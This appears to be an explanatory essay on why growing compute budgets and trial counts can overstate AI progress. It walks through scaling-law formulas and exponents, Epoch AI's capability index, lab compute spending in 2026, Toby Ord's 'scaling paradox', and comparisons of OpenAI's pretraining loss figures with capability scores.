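# Why more spending and more trial runs can mislead people about AI progress

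## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the resources that go into it. Technology companies publish what they spend on chips and data centres, AI developers describe ever larger research programmes, and a prediction seems to follow: spending has doubled, laboratories are running ten times as many experiments, so AI will soon be much better. The argument against this inference is that it promises too much. It rests on four premises:

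1. Each further unit of compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running a model) buys less improvement than the one before.
2. The results that developers report are often the best of many runs, and the best of many runs owes something to luck.
3. Observers treat inputs as if they were outputs. They hear that a budget has doubled and expect something like a doubling in what AI can do.
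4. Forecasts that people formed in this way have erred on the high side.

Therefore, expectations that people draw from spending and trial counts will tend to exceed the real gains.

Diminishing returns mislead only people who don't allow for them. A forecaster who knows that spending ten times as much brings a modest improvement will predict a modest improvement, and a reader who knows that a score is the best of fifty runs can discount it. The argument therefore needs evidence about how people judge AI progress as well as about the AI systems. The claim about past forecasts is the most open to challenge of the four, because AI has recently exceeded many of them.

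The conclusion is about gain per unit of input, so it is compatible with rapid progress over time. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to some test score. The second 10 points then take ten times as much compute as the first, which is a steeply diminishing return. But a company that multiplies its compute by ten every year gains 10 points a year, and one that does so every six months gains 20. Someone who accepts all four premises can expect AI to improve very fast, as long as inputs keep multiplying or methods keep improving.

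### Training a model and measuring it

A training run is one complete attempt to train a model, whether a small experiment or the large final run behind a released product. It usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers track this stage by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards outputs that score well, such as a computer program that passes its tests. Once the model is in use, producing each answer takes computation, called inference compute, and users can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem several times.

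The same amount of compute adds more capability in some of these uses than in others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says that training techniques differ in how much capability they add for a given amount of compute. The statement that compute has doubled is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the compute was used for.

To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. A benchmark is informative only for a while. When every good model scores near 100%, it no longer shows which is better. A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the statistical framework behind one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It places the capability of models and the difficulty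 of benchmarks on the same line, and links the two to test scores by an S-shaped curve. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

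The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting one 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and a 2025 model, GPT-5, at 150. It treats the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it warns that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. This matters a lot for the first premise, because whether returns look poor depends partly on the unit used to measure them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute behind the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Multiplying the compute each year only to add points to the score looks like diminishing returns. However, when Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of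 task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means that the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year, faster than the compute. Better methods also contributed to the gain, so neither comparison isolates the effect of compute.

The same dashboard shows that the pace of capability gains only loosely follows any single input. Models gained 6 index points a year until the first "reasoning" models arrived in September 2024. The rate has since more than doubled, although Epoch AI fits one steady growth rate to training compute across both periods. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

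Charts of these quantities usually have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. This makes fast growth readable but also hides cost. For example, an older report by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, projected how often AI-written computer programs would pass their tests as the training budget grew: about 65% at $10 million, 75% at $100 million, 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion. On a logarithmic axis, these four points fit on a page. On an ordinary axis with the $10 million model one millimetre from the left edge, the $1 trillion model would be 100 metres from that edge.

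Those projections are the starkest form of the first premise, but by the time CSET published, record pass rates had already exceeded the rate projected for a trillion dollars of spending, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models. The diminishing returns were real, but only for one method with everything else held fixed.

### Input, score, capability and value

Inferring better AI from more spending conflates four separate things. Input is what goes into development, such as dollars, chips or experiments. The test score is a model's result on a particular benchmark. Capability is what the model can do across tasks, including untested ones, and practical value is what people gain from using it.

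An invented example shows how spending, test scores, capability and practical benefit can each rise without the next one rising. A company sells an AI bookkeeper and tests it on 500 invoice problems. In spring it doubles its compute budget, but half the new chips arrive late and the rest run experiments that fail, so the score stays at 70%. In summer the staff train the model on practice problems that closely resemble the test, make twenty versions and publish the best result, 80%. Customers then send in invoices with unfamiliar layouts, and the model gets as many wrong as before, so its capability hasn't improved despite the higher score. In autumn a better training method halves the model's mistakes on invoices of every kind. But customers save no time, because their accountants still have to check each entry before signing the books, and checking takes as long as ever.

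Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks, which causes its index to overrate some models. It sees signs that developers of open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) do this more aggressively. To limit the effect, it runs its own tests and includes results from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the developer.

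But the steps from one quantity to the next can also magnify a gain. If the bookkeeper's error rate fell slightly further, so that accountants felt safe checking one entry in fifty, a small rise in capability would save most of their hours. CSET acknowledged that fairly small improvements might "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, goes further, arguing that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative and a higher rate is a bonus. It also argues that a higher benchmark score suggests that one model is better than another but cannot show by how much.

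That conflicts less than it seems to with an index whose points are meant to be equal in size. Equal steps on the Epoch index are equal steps in a statistical model of test scores, and nothing in the formula above makes them equal steps in usefulness. This complicates the argument about spending, which holds only if the losses between money and value outweigh the magnifications, and only evidence can settle whether they do.

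### The inputs in 2026

The best-known input figure is the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the companies' guidance as about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

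Little of this spending goes directly to research on better models. Google told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres with useful lives of seven to forty years. A jump in capital spending therefore buys computing that will be used over many years. The leading AI developers also probably use less than half of the world's AI compute between them, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI.

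The developers' own spending is a closer measure of effort. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023; the figure for its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is growing threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $567 billion in Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* comes from the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. It is an upper limit on future plans, and someone who reads only the headline could easily mistake it for effort already under way.

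The growth rate of the input to AI progress depends on which input is measured. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year and the training compute fivefold. The two are consistent, since a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year and 3.5 times 1.49 is a little over 5. The total computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5 times a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds even faster growth in OpenAI researchers' use of AI programming tools, valued at list prices. If use doubled every month for a year, it would grow about four-thousandfold. Nobody would infer that research results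 had grown as much, but people make the same inference when they take a doubled budget to mean doubled progress.

A bigger training run also no longer reliably means a better model. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. OpenAI used to increase training compute around a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Anthropic has since said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. The forum user backslashN (2026) drew attention to this statement in *backslashN's Shortform*, where a commenter pointed out that it says "most", so the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could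 have used more. Even so, some models that advanced the frontier used about a fifth of the compute of the largest known run, or less, so judging them by the size of their training runs would have underestimated them.

### Experiments and final runs

Most research compute never goes into a model that the public sees. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

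The estimate is rough. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. To estimate spending on final runs, it calculated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the likely size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rent per chip ($1.50 to $3 an hour). Middle values give nearly $400 million, so GPT-4.5 makes up most of the total for final runs.

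Final training runs also took a minority of research compute spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. When the two companies listed their shares in January 2026, they had to disclose this spending, which was $141 million and $216 million respectively over the periods covered. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these sums with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain figure for one video model, and it drops to about 12% when that model's family is excluded.

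Denain and Wu add that these are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Three companies are also a small sample, and the OpenAI figures are two years old. Newer disclosures divide research compute differently. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute. Its snapshot of one week in July, summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, put AI-driven research at about 12% and safety work at about 6%. Neither figure shows how much compute went to final runs.

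If the proportions still hold, higher research spending mainly means more and larger trials. Some of those trials fail, which is useful to know but doesn't by itself improve a model. Their value also depends on the ideas behind them. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers who lack compute cannot tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and that chips are of little use without ideas to test on them. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments may have ten times as many good ideas to test, or it may be testing less promising ideas that it would previously have skipped.

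## What diminishing returns means in AI scaling laws

The premise that each further unit of compute buys less than the one before rests mainly on scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. The basic formula for compute is a power law with a constant added:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

C is the training compute, and L is the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is not fully predictable. After "the capital of France is", one word is nearly certain, but after "my sister's name is", even a perfect predictor would usually be wrong. The remaining term, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

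In the scaling formula, multiplying compute by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−a), wherever the developer starts. Each tenfold increase therefore removes the same fraction of a shrinking remainder, but requires ten times as much compute as the last one. The pattern may not continue forever. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local empirical model because different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

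### One formula, several rates of return

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted the version that made scaling laws famous. They left out the floor E and found an exponent of 0.050 for compute. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. They saw no sign of the trend bending, but pointed out that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

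Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained over 400 models and described the loss with separate terms for N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D, the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The A term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the B term is the loss due to its limited training. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters,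 with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but about four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, so allocating compute better had improved performance without using more of it.

When compute is split optimally between model size and training text, the formula simplifies to the compute-only version, with an exponent of about 0.154. Ten times the compute then removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute.

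Ninety is very far from a million, and much of the difference comes from what each calculation measures. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the Chinchilla formula with the numbers filled in: L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155). It gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
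|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.416 | 2.116 | |
| 10^23 | 0.291 | 1.991 | 5.9% |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | 4.4% |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 | 3.2% |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 2.3% |

Increasing compute from 10^25 to 10^26 removes 30% of the reducible loss, which is 2.3% of the total loss. No amount of compute could halve the total loss of the model in the top row, because the result would be below the floor of 1.7. A model with a loss of 2.116 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.3 equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss to 1.800 reduces that number to 6.0 and takes ten thousand times as much compute.

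The exponent also depends on the training text and how the software splits it into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 for the reducible loss in its own experiments. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, argue that the floor makes matters worse for AI developers. They had earlier called scaling unsustainable because, with an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. Critics answered that leaving out the floor had made the exponents look too small. Succi and colleagues reply that including the floor makes the total loss fall even more slowly at large scale. Their arithmetic is right, as the last column of the table shows. But if the floor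 really is the unpredictability of text, the total loss flattens because the model is approaching the best possible score, and it would flatten there even with a perfectly efficient training method. The increase in resources needed to remove the reducible part of the loss is a fairer test of efficiency, and that increase is large but far less than a millionfold.

### The Scaling Paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on the website of the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord asks how AI progress can be so impressive if the returns to scale are so poor. He begins with OpenAI's chart for its o1 reasoning model, which shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a nearly straight line as compute increases. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. When steady gains require exponentially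 more compute, computer scientists usually take that as a sign of brute force.

OpenAI's GPT models follow the same pattern. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used about 4×10^21, 3×10^23 and 2×10^25 FLOP, so each successor used around 70 times as much as the model before it. People could easily see the improvement, but Ord remarks that in any other field people would expect a visible improvement from a seventyfold increase in resources.

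The charts in Kaplan and colleagues' paper are easy to misread because both axes are logarithmic. A straight line on such axes indicates a power law, but its steepness on the page means little, since each axis stretches to fill the frame. The compute axis spans many powers of ten, while the loss axis spans about half of one. The loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Ord, who calls the scaling laws "a proof of poor but predictable scaling", defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. By that measure, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th.

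Adding a constant floor to a power law makes the curve bend on log-log axes, even when the reducible loss follows a perfect power law. The bend in the Chinchilla curve is therefore no evidence that the reducible loss has become harder to reduce. Ord concludes from the bend that returns are even worse than a power law, which is the weakest step in the essay.

Ord argues that AI progress can be impressive per year but not per dollar. His essay uses an estimate that training compute grows fourfold a year. With the Chinchilla exponent, that growth removes about 19% of the reducible loss each year, which looks like steady progress. But each year's reduction takes four times as much compute as the last and is slightly smaller in absolute terms, so a unit of added compute removes only about a fifth as much loss as it did a year earlier. Cheaper chips slow the decline in progress per dollar but don't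 reverse it.

Spending that brings poor returns in loss can still be very profitable if revenue grows quickly enough as quality improves. Ord thinks that leaders of AI companies found the scaling laws attractive because they saw a lot of room to increase spending and an enormous prize, potentially including the replacement of more than half of human labour. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, where Ord took questions about his essays, a reader raised OpenAI's claim that the value of its models grows exponentially along with their cost. Valuing AI work at a constant human wage would make a task twice as long worth exactly twice as much, which the reader thought implausibly simple. The reader had no data on how value changes with capability and asked whether anyone did.

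In his comments in the thread, Ord says he thinks developers turned to reinforcement learning and inference compute because scaling was still comparatively cheap there, and that once those become expensive too, they will mix both with pretraining. Diminishing returns in one use of compute give developers a reason to move spending to another, so a curve for pretraining alone can't describe all AI progress.

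### When diminishing returns would be news

In November 2024, before Ord's essay, Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model had fallen short of the company's hopes. In Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, the economist Scott Sumner took the report as support for his scepticism. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks wouldn't know ten times as much after reading a hundred. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI scaling, replied in the comments that this was true and that AI developers already knew it in detail. Returns had diminished from the start, and developers were using the power laws that described the decline to plan their models. Gwern's one-line post *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* says that the phrase really means results worse than the known power laws predict.

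Gwern also listed what such a shortfall might be. The training run might have broken down, or the model might have learned less from its text than expected. The developer might have increased compute only tenfold, when earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The model might predict text as well as expected from the curve without doing better on benchmarks, or do better on benchmarks without seeming more useful to customers. Gwern pointed out that these have different causes and implications for future progress, yet a newspaper could report any of them as diminishing returns.

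An invented example shows the differences between four claims that people often confuse. A developer multiplies its compute by ten each year, and the formula predicts that its reducible loss will fall from 0.200 to 0.140 and then to 0.098.

- Returns diminish if the losses come out exactly as predicted. The first tenfold increase removes 0.060 and the second only 0.042, at ten times the cost.
- Returns fall below the fitted curve if the second increase gets the loss down only to, say, 0.120.
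- Progress slows if the developer can now only double its compute each year. The formula still holds, but the reducible loss falls by 10% a year instead of 30%.
- Progress stops if neither compute nor methods improve any further, or if there is nothing left to improve.

Scaling laws show only that returns diminish. Progress can even speed up while pretraining yields smaller gains than its scaling curve predicts, if developers find a better use for their compute.

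When a large run does worse than the curve predicts, the result is also hard to interpret, because the problem may be a bad extrapolation rather than a failure of training. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula, fitted to smaller runs, predicts the loss of larger ones. The errors grew as the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs widened.

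### Better methods and the exponent

So far, Ord's argument has assumed a fixed training method. He acknowledges that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but says this only lowers the constant in front of the formula and doesn't change the exponent. He adds that computer scientists don't consider it great progress to reduce the constant factor of an algorithm whose resource use grows exponentially.

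That comparison understates the effect of a constant that keeps falling. A single threefold reduction is modest, but ten in a row divide the resources needed to reach a given loss by about 59,000. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) bases its account of scaling on this kind of compounding. It distinguishes the work required to train a model from the electricity, time and hardware needed to perform that work. Diminishing returns make the required work grow quickly, while better chips, software and methods reduce the resources needed for each unit of it.

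Lu's formula for progress over time shows how much efficiency gains matter. Suppose a developer uses the same physical resources every year, and efficiency doubles every two years. After ten years, it will have accumulated about 90 times its starting compute, enough to halve the reducible loss at the Chinchilla exponent. Without efficiency gains, it would have accumulated 11 times its starting compute and reduced that loss by about 31%. Scaling can therefore stay worthwhile even if the exponent never changes. But Lu says this requires efficiency to keep doubling, which is not guaranteed.

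Experiments are needed to test the other half of Ord's claim, that better methods don't change the exponent. If an old and a new method have the same exponent, the new one reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the new method has a larger exponent, that factor grows with scale. For example, if the old method's exponent were 0.10 and the new one's were 0.12, the factor would grow 2.5-fold each time the new method's compute increased a hundredfold.

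*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical study, supported Ord. It inferred progress from the published results of many models and found that changes in the exponents contributed negligibly to past gains. Gundlach and colleagues instead retrained small models with and without particular innovations. They wanted to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even with generous allowances for innovations they had not tested.

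The researchers found most of the missing improvement when they compared methods across scales. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a larger exponent than the LSTM, the older design it replaced. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels gives a 352-fold advantage. Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's way of dividing the budget also reduced the compute needed by more at larger scales, reaching 3.7-fold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct. That total was 3,360-fold, still well short of 22,000.

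Ord is right about many smaller improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four post-2017 refinements from a modern transformer, the exponent barely changed. But his claim fails for the transformer itself, the largest advance they studied. The evidence is seriously limited, because the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. The large multiples come from extending the fitted lines across many powers of ten, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change them a lot. The study also covers methods only up to 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning.

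Newer experiments suggest that even small refinements can differ in how their benefits change as models grow. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, on models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Models trained with the standard optimizer, AdamW, needed up to 40% more compute to reach the same loss as those trained with the paper's new optimizer, whose advantage persisted or grew with scale. Two rival optimizers also beat AdamW, but by less as the models got bigger.

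When an innovation helps more at larger scale, it is harder to credit progress to either money or ideas. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend entirely on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of one design appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer, because only the size of the models is changing. If much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as models grow, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress as well.

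*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because their employers were scaling up. If so, a shortage of compute might lead them to methods that work well at small scale, and the past link between compute and efficiency would be a poor guide to the future.

### Why the exponents are small

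Whether anyone can escape the poor returns depends partly on why the exponents are small. Succi and colleagues favour a geometric explanation from earlier work, in which a model approximates a smooth pattern with many small patches and the pattern varies along d independent directions. Halving the width of every patch cuts the error 16-fold but requires 2^d times as many patches, which gives an exponent of 4/d. The exponent is 0.1 for forty directions and 0.04 for the roughly one hundred they suggest for modern chatbots. Rougher patterns would lower the exponent further. They conclude that developers should look for different kinds of model instead of building larger ones.

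Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attribute the slow decline in loss mainly to the design of the models. They identify three general mechanisms, one being the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Their theory gives exponents of one third for both model size and data. Because compute must be split between the two, its exponent is one sixth, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. These predictions fit published results from several families of models. If the theory is right, changes in data and architectural details alter only the constants, much as Ord said. But Liu and Gore present it as a hypothesis that needs further testing, and they hope that studying it will reveal ways to reach better exponents.

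Other results tie the exponents to the training data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of text to predict how loss falls with more data: how quickly the statistical link between tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra bit of context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions closely matched the results of models trained on two collections of text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives mixed evidence on the role of the data. Models trained on random walks through a random network followed power laws even though the data contained none, which suggests that scaling laws don't require special patterns in language. However, when the complexity of the data varied, one of the two measured exponents changed steadily with it.

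The disagreement matters for forecasts because the theories imply different remedies. Developers might improve returns by changing what models learn from if the data determines the exponent, or by changing the models' design if the design does. None of this work shows that poor returns are unavoidable for every learning system. Ord himself notes that people reach general intelligence without reading an internet's worth of text, which means that much more efficient methods must be possible.

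### Whether smaller developers catch up

If returns diminish, a leader's extra spending should eventually buy very little advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson model this as a competition between two developers. One always spends $1,000 on each training run, while the leader starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from the same improvements in hardware (1.4-fold a year) and algorithms (2.8-fold a year).

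The gap in loss between the leader and its rival first widens and then narrows. With the paper's numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as its rival, but the gap has shrunk to about 0.09 because both are close to the floor. The paper infers that cheap, "meek" models will approach the capabilities of the best ones, and that limits on training compute alone may not stop advanced capabilities from spreading widely.

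The paper's evidence, from 2025, was mixed. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use had been catching up with the best models at any price. For training cost, the paper had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute, and by that measure the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

The later study led by the same researcher, Hans Gundlach, also weakens the model's assumption that the $1,000 developer gets the full 2.8-fold improvement each year. If new algorithms help large runs more than small ones, that developer will get less. With only a 1.6-fold improvement each year, the gap after ten years would be about 0.23 instead of 0.09, so convergence still happens, but much later.

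The most important assumption is that both developers train their models to predict the same fixed body of text. There is then a best possible score, and everyone who keeps improving must converge on it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may break this assumption, because models can then learn skills that human text doesn't contain. They also mention that a slight edge can decide contests between AI systems, and that the leader's advantage lasts longer on multi-step tasks.

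Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on kinds of training to which, by the paper's own account, its model may not apply. This training had a different objective from predicting fixed text, so a curve showing how well models predict fixed text could not have forecast the faster rise in Epoch AI's capability index since then.

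## Whether lower prediction loss means a more capable model

Scaling laws describe loss, but forecasters want to know about capability. If capability tracks loss, the poor returns in the formula also apply to capability. Until late 2026, outsiders could hardly check this for the best models, because developers kept their loss figures private. On 22 November, OpenAI released such figures for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the essay presenting the figures, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that the many techniques developers apply to models mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced (Pachocki, 2026). He therefore wants AI companies to use loss as a common measure for safety limits.

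### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. Because the code is private, a model is unlikely to have memorised it from the internet. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated. At each position in the sample, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and these losses are then averaged. If a model gave the right tokens in a three-token snippet probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the losses would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average would be 1.03. OpenAI calls this average loss log-perplexity.

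Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same task. A program that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in about −log₂(p) bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to 1.30 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10. The GPT-4.5 team, which built a large OpenAI model released in early 2025, took the same view of pretraining. According to a summary hosted by the software company Weights & Biases, the team reasoned that a model can compress unseen text well only if it has discovered structure in it, and they trusted loss more than benchmarks.

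GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Between those losses, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next important capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks AI could contribute to breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

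Two days after OpenAI's release, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

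### Equal loss, unequal capability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, he set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the numbers:

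| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting code, yet they differ by 22 points in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 in capability. These capability scores come from one of OpenAI's rivals, but Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

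GPT-4.5 is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a bigger pretraining run will produce a proportionally better model. Its final run cost nearly $400 million by Epoch AI's middle estimate. The run clearly improved loss, and the model scored 10 points above GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o without a similar improvement in loss.

This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.5. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering but did not train GPT-4.5 this way, so its score reflects better pretraining without the later stage that might have made the most of it. The index also draws heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, and may underweight broader knowledge. And because OpenAI has not published what the reinforcement learning for o1 and o3 cost, we can compare the sizes of the gains but not the gains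 per dollar. Even so, anyone judging the models by their loss, or by the size of their pretraining runs, would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

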